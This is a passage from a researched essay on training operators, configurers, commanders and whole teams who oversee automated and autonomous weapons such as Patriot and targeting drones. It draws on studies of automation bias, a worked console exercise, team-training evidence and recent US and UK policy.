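These groups were small, the students had used the system for only two days, and an aid that misses two faults in ten fails far more often than an army would usually accept. It is unclear whether the effect would last for months with a weapon that almost never fails. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, even in experts, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. These conclusions are compatible with the Berlin results if practice with failures makes some errors rarer without eliminating them.

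In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson and colleagues (2023) had thirty teams of three fly a simulated drone. One member of each team secretly worked for the researchers and played the part of an autonomous machine. Before the missions, teams trained in coordination or in trust calibration, or had a control training. The researchers then made the automation fail during the missions. This design suits the question better than a before-and-after survey because it can separate the effect of the training from that of spending more time in the simulator. With perhaps ten teams for each kind of training, however, it can detect only large differences.

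Researchers also need a good way to measure trust before and after a course. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a US Army programme that developed a survey for soldiers who use AI weapon systems. The researchers joined soldiers on a live exercise, recorded their problems, and rebuilt the exercise in a virtual environment with the same terrain and controllers. Trainers could use similar methods to test whether a course makes soldiers trust a weapon more where it is reliable and less where it isn't.

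### Seven proposals from Patriot crews

In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019), 29 Patriot operators, trainers and evaluators ranked eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. They ranked not fully understanding how the system works first and automation bias second to last. Many soldiers said the Army had stressed the dangers of automation bias so much that they would not simply go along with the machine. The Berlin students had also been warned, but the warning helped them little. Warrant officers, who usually know the system best, worried about automation bias more than others did, though the groups were too small for a reliable comparison.

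Drzymala and colleagues then proposed seven changes to training.

1. Score the skills of supervision directly, as well as results such as destroying a missile.
2. Teach operators why the system does something, including its limits, and not only which switches to use.
3. Give them an early mental picture of how the system, the crew and the headquarters fit together.
4. Have them trace the later effects of an action by talking through scenarios away from the equipment.
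5. Teach crews proven ways to divide work and share information, which many now discover by trial and error.
6. Teach which data and messages a crew needs to follow the situation, and where they come from.
7. Train people in one another's jobs before they deploy.

These proposals are based on interviews and earlier research, and the paper doesn't report testing them. The first seems the most urgent, because without a way to measure how well people supervise the weapon, nobody can tell whether the other six proposals improve supervision. The second would address the problem the soldiers considered biggest. They said they had learned much of what they knew about the system on their own, often during deployments.

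### One exercise in full

The following exercise is invented but borrows from the 2003 F-18 shootdown and the first problem in the Cognitive Skills Trainer, which involves a suspicious track labelled as a ballistic missile. In that problem, 14 soldiers chose to put the track on hold, nine asked battalion headquarters to verify it, and one chose to let the system engage automatically.

The trainee sits at a simulated Patriot console. She has been briefed that no missile attack is expected and that an F-18 will cross the area on its way home. The launchers are ready and the battery is in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Before the exercise starts, the coach asks her what the battery will do if a missile track appears and she does nothing, and she should answer that it will fire.

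For twenty minutes the trainee watches ordinary air traffic. Then a track labelled "ballistic missile" appears eight kilometres from an F-18, and a clock shows 45 seconds until launch. The track is false, caused by interference from another radar, but she doesn't know that. The coach expects her to make four checks.

| Check | What she should find or do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if I do nothing? | The battery fires, so she puts the track on hold | 5 seconds |
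| Does it move like a missile? | It appeared in mid-air and jumps sideways between radar updates | 10 seconds |
| Has an independent sensor seen it? | The next battery's own radar shows nothing there | 20 seconds |
| What else could our missile hit? | The F-18 | 5 seconds |

That leaves five seconds to decide whether to release the hold. The hold comes first because she can reverse it, but she may be unable to call back a missile.

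The call to the next battery is worth the 20 seconds. Suppose labels like this one are right 80% of the time. The other radar detects 95% of real missiles and, because the interference is local, shows the same false track only 5% of the time. If it shows nothing, the chance that the missile is real falls to

(0.8 × 0.05) ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

If sideways jumps are also ten times as common in false tracks as in real ones, the chance falls to about 2%. But she has to ask whether the other crew detected the track independently. If they are looking at a copy of her own track, sent over the data network, their "yes, we see it" adds no information and the chance is still 80%.

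The exercise needs a second version in which the missile is real, because a trainee who practised only with false tracks would learn to hold every time. The briefing, the label and the F-18 are the same, but the track falls in a smooth arc and the other radar also detects it. The trainee must release the hold before the 45 seconds are up, and warn the F-18 if possible. Graves and colleagues point out that a missile that gets through could do far more harm than a friendly-fire accident.

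For each run, the coach records whether the trainee placed the hold in time, which checks she made before deciding, and what she decided. A trainee who places the hold late or not at all fails the run, whatever else she did. Over 20 runs, ten with false tracks and ten with real missiles, the coach counts firing at false tracks separately from holding fire on real missiles. A trainee who holds nine of the ten false tracks and fires at eight of the ten real missiles has a detection sensitivity of about 2.1. One who holds all 20 has a perfect record on false tracks but can't tell them from missiles. The commander should decide in advance how many mistakes of each kind are acceptable.

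The Cognitive Skills Trainer's scoring method would miss an important error here. It squares the difference between the trainee's rank and the experts' rank for each option, then adds up the squares. Suppose the experts rank "hold" first, "ask for verification" second and "report the anomaly" third, and give a 4 to the two options they leave out, "wait" and "engage automatically". A trainee who ranks verification first and hold second scores 2, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 26 (worst). A trainee who gets the first two right but puts "wait" third instead of "report the anomaly" also scores 2. The program would label both answers "similar" to the experts'. But the first error is more serious than forgetting a report, because if the trainee spends too long on the radio asking for verification, the battery fires before she places the hold.

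Expert answers are still useful when a problem has no single clear solution, as long as trainees can question those answers. Graves and colleagues found that a panel of experienced Patriot soldiers rarely agreed on everything, and some trainees argued with the panel's reasoning.

The review begins before the trainee learns whether the track was real, so that hindsight doesn't affect her answers. The coach asks what she believed at five, 20 and 40 seconds, and why. Then they replay the screen together. If she held fire but never called the other battery, the coach explains that she would also have held fire against a real missile. If she called, heard that the other radar saw nothing, and fired anyway because she thought a hill blocked its view, the coach looks at the map with her. If the map shows she was right about the hill, her decision was reasonable even though the result was terrible.

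Finally, the coach changes one fact, such as putting the other radar out of action or starting the clock at 20 seconds, and asks what she would do. Her answer shows whether she understands the reasons for the checks or has only memorised their order.

### How a surprise becomes routine

Hawley and colleagues support the Defense Science Board's call for surprises in training, but warn against simply adding the events of 2003 to the scenarios. They cite the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who pointed out that once an abnormal event enters a training programme, repetition makes it normal. Crews learn to handle that event without learning that it is one of many that could occur, including ones nobody has seen yet.

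Trainees also learn to recognise the scenario. Hawley and colleagues estimate that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because people start trying to beat the exercise, though they may not realise it. Suppose a friendly jet is near nine of the ten false tracks in the 20 runs, but near only one of the ten real missiles. A trainee who holds fire whenever she sees a jet, and fires otherwise, will get 18 of 20 right without making any checks. If she followed the same rule in a war, she would hold fire on a real missile when an F-18 was nearby.

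To prevent this, the designer should make sure that trainees can't guess the answer from the jet, the briefing or the time of day. The designer should also vary the cause of the error. One false track might come from interference, another from a software fault and another from an enemy decoy. The final test should include a kind of error that did not appear in the exercises, because otherwise it may only measure memory.

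If half of the machine's missile labels in training are false, an operator may expect the same rate at her unit. She should know the real rate, and some exercises should run for hours without the machine making a mistake. These exercises would be dull and expensive, but they would be closer to the actual job.

### What training cannot repair

Training cannot give an operator more time before the weapon fires. Even if practice halved the 40 seconds that the four checks take, an operator whose weapon fires after eight seconds could not finish them in time.

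It can't supply independent information either. Without the second radar and the track's movements, the trainee in the exercise would have to decide based on an 80% chance that the missile was real, and no coach could improve that estimate.

Instructors cannot teach crews about faults that nobody has found yet. Other faults appear only when people are tired. Drzymala and colleagues report that Patriot crews on deployment typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time, and that sustained attention is hard to train at home because soldiers seldom watch a screen for that long there. Shorter shifts would probably help more than further training in staying alert.

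An army's career system can also waste good training. Hawley and colleagues point out that commissioned officers in Army aviation eventually move on to staff work and command, while warrant officers keep flying and become experts. Hawley's team wants air defence to develop its operators in a similar way. If the Army moves a lieutenant to another job soon after she has learned to spot false tracks, the next crew has to learn the skill from the beginning.

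Before paying for a longer course, an army could test its best instructors at the console, with the same time limit and display as an ordinary operator. If they can tell the false tracks from the real missiles, other people can probably learn to do it. If they can't, the army should spend the money on engineering instead.

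## Training commanders, configurers and whole teams

Even an expert operator has to work with the order that a commander gave and the settings that a configurer chose. Schraagen, in *Introduction to Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, cites the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof's point that several people share control over an attack, and that some exercise it before anyone activates the weapon. In the ambulance case, training the operator for two years would not have saved anyone, because the sergeant and the commander had made the mistakes that mattered before the launch.

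Training only the operators also pushes blame towards them. If an operator has 200 recorded hours in a simulator and her commander has had a one-hour briefing, she is the only one who can't plead ignorance, even if people died because of the commander's order.

### What each post must be able to do

A commander must be able to predict what an order will do in the weapon's current mode. In 2003 the officer who ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" did not realise that this would fire a missile. The missile hit an F-18. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main American policy on these weapons, requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, for example by showing which actions the person must take and which the system will take. But a commander may give orders from another room, without seeing the display.

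This skill is easy to test. Suppose a unit's drones have three modes (search only, attack with approval, and attack unless stopped), the radio link either works or doesn't, and the drones are either on the ground or in the air. That makes 12 situations, so with five common orders the commander has 60 predictions to make, and an examiner could test them all in an afternoon. The examiner should look at which predictions are wrong as well as how many, because a commander who gets 57 right is still dangerous if the other three are orders that start an attack when she thought they would only prepare for one.

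Commanders may soon have to predict further ahead. In an April 2026 revision of its targeting doctrine, the Pentagon envisioned "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. But if the doctrine becomes practice, an order will work more like a standing permission, and the commander will need to know everything it permits until she withdraws it.

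She also has to judge whether several reports really support one another. In 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong position, wounding two Rangers. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls immediately telling his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

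Ramos argues from this that people should keep the decision to kill in close combat, because machines compute but don't judge. The story is weak evidence for that, since human judgment failed, and he accepts that software which flagged contradictions might have helped. It is better evidence for how to train commanders, because people who have heard that the enemy is near are more likely to see the enemy, like the dog handlers who had been told what the red paper meant. Commanders should practise asking each observer what that observer knew before looking.

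A configurer must know the conditions in which each setting was tested. Suppose that in tests on dry roads in daylight, a drone at one threshold mistook three of 300 civilian vehicles, or 1%, for rocket launchers. The unit will attack on a wet night, and the tests in those conditions covered only 20 vehicles, with no mistakes. A configurer who sees only "1%" and "0%" may think the drone works better on wet nights. Her exam should include a few missions that no tested setting fits, so that the right answer is sometimes to refuse to choose one.

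A legal adviser must be able to understand the same report, because the law requires a judgment about expected civilian harm. Even if the true error rate were 14%, a test of 20 vehicles would show no mistakes about one time in 20, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. The larger test's result would be similarly unlikely if the true rate were much above 2.6%. An adviser doesn't need to do this calculation in her head, but she should know to ask how many vehicles are behind each percentage and whether any of them were ambulances.

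The reviewing lawyer may not have long to ask questions. A Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons calls for legal reviews generally within ten days and tells approval authorities to treat delay as an operational risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a copy of the official release. The ten days start only when the reviewer has the necessary information. She therefore has some power to slow the process if she knows which test results count as necessary, but without that knowledge she will probably approve what she is given.

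### One drone unit, post by post

The table shows one way to divide the work in a hypothetical unit. The unit's drones search for rocket launchers and attack them unless the operator stops the attack.

| Post | Decision owned | Knowledge required | How it is tested | What is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's representative | Which software version to offer the unit | What changed since the last version | Predicts which old test results no longer hold | Version, changes and training data |
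| Intelligence officer | Which places the drones must avoid | Age and source of each report | Finds three outdated entries planted in a list | Source and date of each entry |
| Legal adviser | Whether to advise that the planned use is lawful | What the test results can and can't show | Reads a report that leaves out an important condition | The advice and the results behind it |
| Configurer | Target types, search area, time limit and threshold | Conditions in which each setting was tested | Chooses settings for ten missions, two of which no setting fits | Old and new settings, with reasons |
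| Commander | Whether to launch | What each order does in each mode | Predicts the weapon's next action before the simulator shows it | The order, the mode and what she knew |
| Operator | Whether to stop a particular attack | Signs that the software is wrong | Handles a mix of real and false targets | Alerts, checks made and response times |

The Pentagon already requires part of what the last column lists. Under an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Those records would help an inquiry with the first row, but the instruction covers software production, not what a configurer enters at the front.

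The table makes nobody responsible for ending a mission when conditions change. Suppose fog comes down fifteen minutes after launch, and nobody has tested the drones in fog. The configurer knows they weren't tested, but her work is finished and she may be asleep. The operator sees the fog on her screen but doesn't know what the tests covered. She can stop each attack as it comes, but calling off the whole mission isn't her job. The weather was clear when the commander decided to launch, and the commander has since moved on to something else.

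An exercise can expose this gap in half an hour. The instructor starts the mission in clear weather, adds the fog without announcing it, and records who first mentions it, who ends the mission, and how long that takes. If nobody ends the mission, the instructor should begin the review by asking each person whose job they thought it was. The unit could then give the operator the authority to recall the drones and a card listing the conditions in which they were tested. It should repeat the exercise with smoke or snow, or people will learn to watch only for fog.

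The duties of the intelligence officer and the configurer overlap because both can keep the drones away from a place, the officer by listing it and the configurer by redrawing the search area. Suppose both receive a message that a clinic has moved into the area. If each acts on such messages 90% of the time, independently, both will miss only 1% of them. But each may relax because the other has the message too. If that lowers each person's rate to 60%, both will miss 16%, more than the 10% that one person would miss alone. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than people working alone, which suggests that this worry is realistic.

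The instructor can expose the overlap by sending the message to one of them in some runs, to the other in others, and to both in the rest. No unit will do enough runs to distinguish 10% from 16%, so what people say afterwards matters more than the count. If someone says "I thought you had it", that is enough to justify a change. The unit could make the intelligence officer responsible for every such message and have the configurer read the new boundary back to her.

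Some overlaps in responsibility are worth keeping. Letting the commander and the operator each stop an attack alone does little harm, provided that stopping is usually safe. Overlap causes trouble when two people share a duty to check something and neither knows who is supposed to do it first.

### Evidence on training people together

Training each person separately would not have revealed either problem. In 2008 Eduardo Salas and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 45 studies on whether training teams as teams improves their performance. The correlation between training and performance was 0.39, after correcting for measurement error. If half the teams were trained, a randomly chosen trained team would outperform a randomly chosen untrained one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if training had no effect. That is a substantial benefit, although many of the studies used small teams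 doing simulated tasks for a few hours.

Cross-training, in which people learn one another's jobs, has a more mixed record. In a 1996 experiment, Catherine Volpe and colleagues had 40 pairs of students fly a simulated fighter plane. Pairs who had learned about each other's tasks worked together better and performed better. But when Salas and two colleagues compared three kinds of team training in 2007, training in coordination and adaptation accounted for most of the improvement and cross-training for little of it.

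That makes the Patriot soldiers' proposal to train people in one another's jobs less promising as a way to raise simulator scores. It may still be worth a day or two in a drone unit, because a commander who has spent a morning adjusting the threshold herself, and seeing the system misidentify garden sheds as rocket launchers, is less likely to accept "profile updated" as a briefing. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works.

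Crew resource management teaches a crew to brief one another, divide the work and speak up when the captain seems wrong. Airlines began teaching it around 1980, after accidents in which a junior crew member had noticed the problem but did not press the point. In 2008, Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 evaluations of the training and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour (by convention, at least 0.8 standard deviations) and a medium effect on knowledge (about 0.5). Airline accidents are too rare for these studies to show whether the training prevented any.

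Deaths in surgery are common enough to use as a measure of team training. In 2010 Julia Neily and colleagues reported on a programme in American veterans' hospitals that was based on crew resource management and included checklists and briefings before operations. Surgical deaths fell by 18% in the 74 hospitals that had completed it and by 7% in the 34 that had not yet done so. The hospitals were not assigned at random, and the study can't separate the effect of speaking up from that of the checklists. But it is rare evidence that teaching teamwork changes results outside a simulator. The Navy's investigation of the Gettysburg found a lack of "forceful backup" among the crew, which suggests that a warship's crew could benefit from similar training.

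Practice with disruptions also looks promising. In 2010 Jamie Gorman, Nancy Cooke and Polemnia Amazeen published an experiment in which 26 teams flew nine missions with a simulated drone. Some teams had practised a fixed procedure, some had cross-trained, and some had trained while the researchers interfered with their usual ways of coordinating. Three missions tested how teams coped with new conditions. The teams trained with interference did best in two of them, and the cross-trained teams had the highest average in the third. Each group had only eight or nine teams, so the ranking is less certain than the general finding that drilling a fixed procedure prepared people badly for surprises.

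Everyone on those teams was human. In a 2018 study, Nathan McNeese and colleagues compared ten teams that had a software pilot with ten that had an inexperienced human pilot. The two groups did about equally well on the mission overall, but the teams with the software pilot processed targets less efficiently. Ten more teams, each with an experienced member of the research staff as pilot, did better than both groups on most measures. Software has improved a lot since then, so the comparison between software and people is out of date. The result for the experienced pilot probably still holds, and it suggests that one teammate who coordinates well can improve a whole team.

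A unit can practise losing contact with its drones without any new technology. The instructor cuts the link ten minutes into a practice mission. The configurer, commander and operator each write down where they think the drones are, what the drones may still attack, and when the drones will stop. When the link returns, the team compares the answers with the recording. Under the American directive, a weapon that can't keep to the intended time and area must end the attack or get more input from an operator. Without a link it can't get that input, so it has to stop. If one of the three has written that the drones will carry on searching, either that person or the software is wrong, and the unit needs to find out which before a real mission.

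### New people and new software

A team that has trained together doesn't keep the same members for long. If the six people in the table each serve for two years and leave at different times, the unit gets a new member every four months on average.

Airline crews may be more likely to have accidents when their members are new to each other. In a 1994 review of accidents involving crew error, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that 11 of the 15 with relevant records, or 73%, happened on the crew's first day of flying together. If crews typically fly together for three or four days at a time, only a quarter to a third of flights would be on a first day. The difference is large, although the sample is small.

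New software creates a similar problem. The US Army tests a dog and handler again whenever the dog gets a new handler, but testing a whole unit again after every change would be impractical. A unit with monthly software updates and three new people a year would spend 30 days a year on testing if it ran a two-day test after each change.

A better rule would base the amount of retesting on how the weapon's behaviour has changed. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to that change. Suppose the developer runs the old and new versions on the same 1,000 recorded encounters. Each makes 20 mistakes, so both are 98% accurate, but only five of the mistakes are the same. The operator has learned to recognise the 20 situations in which the old version goes wrong. The new version handles 15 of those correctly but goes wrong in 15 others that she has never seen.

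If the old and new software versions produce the same output on every recording, a short briefing is probably enough. If their errors differ, the operator and the configurer should practise with the new errors, and the legal adviser should see the new results. If the update adds a mode or changes what the weapon does when it loses contact, the whole team should do another exercise, because the commander's predictions may now be wrong too. The certificate should name the people and the software version as well as the conditions, so that anyone can see when it no longer applies.

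When software changes, the American directive requires tests to confirm that critical safety features still work and to identify any new states in which the weapon can operate. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets can also require a new review by senior officials. But the directive sets no point at which people must requalify, and requires only a periodic review of their training. The memorandum on counter-drone weapons forbids the services to repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Somebody has to decide which changes are material, and in the example above, a person who looked only at the 98% would conclude that nothing had changed.

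### What official rules require, and who checks

The American directive sets different training requirements for operators and commanders. The armed services must "certify that operators have been trained in system capabilities, doctrine, and TTPs" (tactics, techniques and procedures). They must also set up and periodically review training so that commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and can't do. Before the services start using certain new weapons, senior officials must verify that commanders have adequate training and use it. The directive also calls for certifying the people who test weapons, but it has no separate requirement for configurers, who may or may not count as operators.

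Some of the weapons with the worst record are exempt from the senior review. The exemption covers weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks while an operator supervises, as long as they select objects and not people as targets. It seems to include Patriot's automatic mode when used against missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Operators must still be certified in either case.

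The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update to this policy within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Defense Secretary to ask how a quick revision would protect soldiers and allies if it shortened testing or limited the judgment of commanders and operators (Gallego, 2026). A yearly review could add requalification after system updates, but it could equally weaken the duty to certify.

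The memorandum also ordered a curriculum on AI for national security within 120 days, to teach staff to use AI systems in line with official guidance and understand the systems' limitations. It doesn't set the curriculum's length or single out people who use weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum leaves accountability for AI to the military chain of command instead of outside regulators. The memorandum's clause on commanders' accountability is about privacy and civil liberties, not mistaken attacks.

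Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI published in November 2024. It implements a set of principles from 2022, one of which is that AI systems and their outputs "must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals". Those individuals could include a configurer or a legal adviser, but the ministry decides who is relevant and how much understanding is appropriate. Each main part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for compliance, so the checking is internal.

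The 2023 Political Declaration, which the United States drafted and 54 states had endorsed by September 2024, is clearer about commanders. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) quotes its training measure, under which states should train everyone who will "use or approve the use of" military AI so that they can make judgments suited to the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. "Approve" plainly covers the commander who orders a launch. But the declaration isn't binding, and nobody inspects the states that endorsed it.

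West argues that existing law on commanders and states is enough to keep someone accountable, and that the priority is to give commanders predictable systems, training and discipline before they take on that liability. This priority is sensible, but the ambulance case shows that a trained commander with a predictable weapon can still lack a fact that someone else has.

Little public evidence shows whether anyone follows these rules. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, published a survey of officials in charge of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project once it was in use. The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines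 had filled three of its ten posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The auditors asked about a 2021 memo on responsible AI, which is guidance and not an order, so their findings don't show that the services fail to certify operators, though they do suggest that few people would notice such a failure.

### Programmes now under way

The United States is creating specialist posts faster than it is publishing details of the training for them. The Navy set up an enlisted specialism in robotics in 2024. In December 2025 the Army created a career field for officers in AI and machine learning, with graduate-level training and practice in building and maintaining AI systems. A memorandum of 1 October 2026 expands the Army's careers in uncrewed systems and robotics, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.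 The Naval Academy has announced a school that will cover robotics and autonomous systems (Soldier Systems, 2026). None of these announcements gives the length of a course in supervising or configuring an autonomous weapon.

Specialist careers could keep skilled people in the job, as Hawley's team wanted for air defence, but they could also do harm if commanders decide that only the specialists need to understand the software.

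Several organisations have had nearly the same name this year. On 21 April, U.S. Southern Command, the American headquarters for Latin America, announced its own Autonomous Warfare Command (*SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Eight days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that the military would soon have a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon whether these were the same command but got no clear answer. On 30 September, Hegseth announced a much larger command for the whole military, under a four-star officer.

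The larger command is supposed to begin work by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its planners were to direct the services on robotics careers by 4 December and propose a commander by 7 January. A separate task force handles training. The command's approved mission covers building and sustaining cheap uncrewed weapons quickly, with no mention of the people who will supervise them. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own career fields, but support in Congress looks weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

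The US Air Force plans to have fighter pilots direct uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside them. In 2025 it set up an experimental unit in Nevada to work out how, and in a test that autumn an F-22 pilot commanded a drone from a tablet in the cockpit. The Air Force appears not to have published a syllabus or course length for these pilots. They would hold two of the posts in the table at once, deciding whether to send the drone and whether to stop it, while also flying a fighter. The exam for commanders would suit them well, particularly if they had to make their predictions during a simulated dogfight.

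Ukraine has more recent experience than anyone. Its drone crews train in state centres, schools run by individual brigades, and private or volunteer academies. Courses last from several days to several weeks and mostly teach crews to fly drones by hand, cope with jamming, and prepare and repair the aircraft. Many instructors come straight from the front, so they can quickly teach students about new enemy tactics. There seems to be no published standard course for people who configure drones that pick their own targets, although Ukrainian forces have been testing such drones in Crimea.
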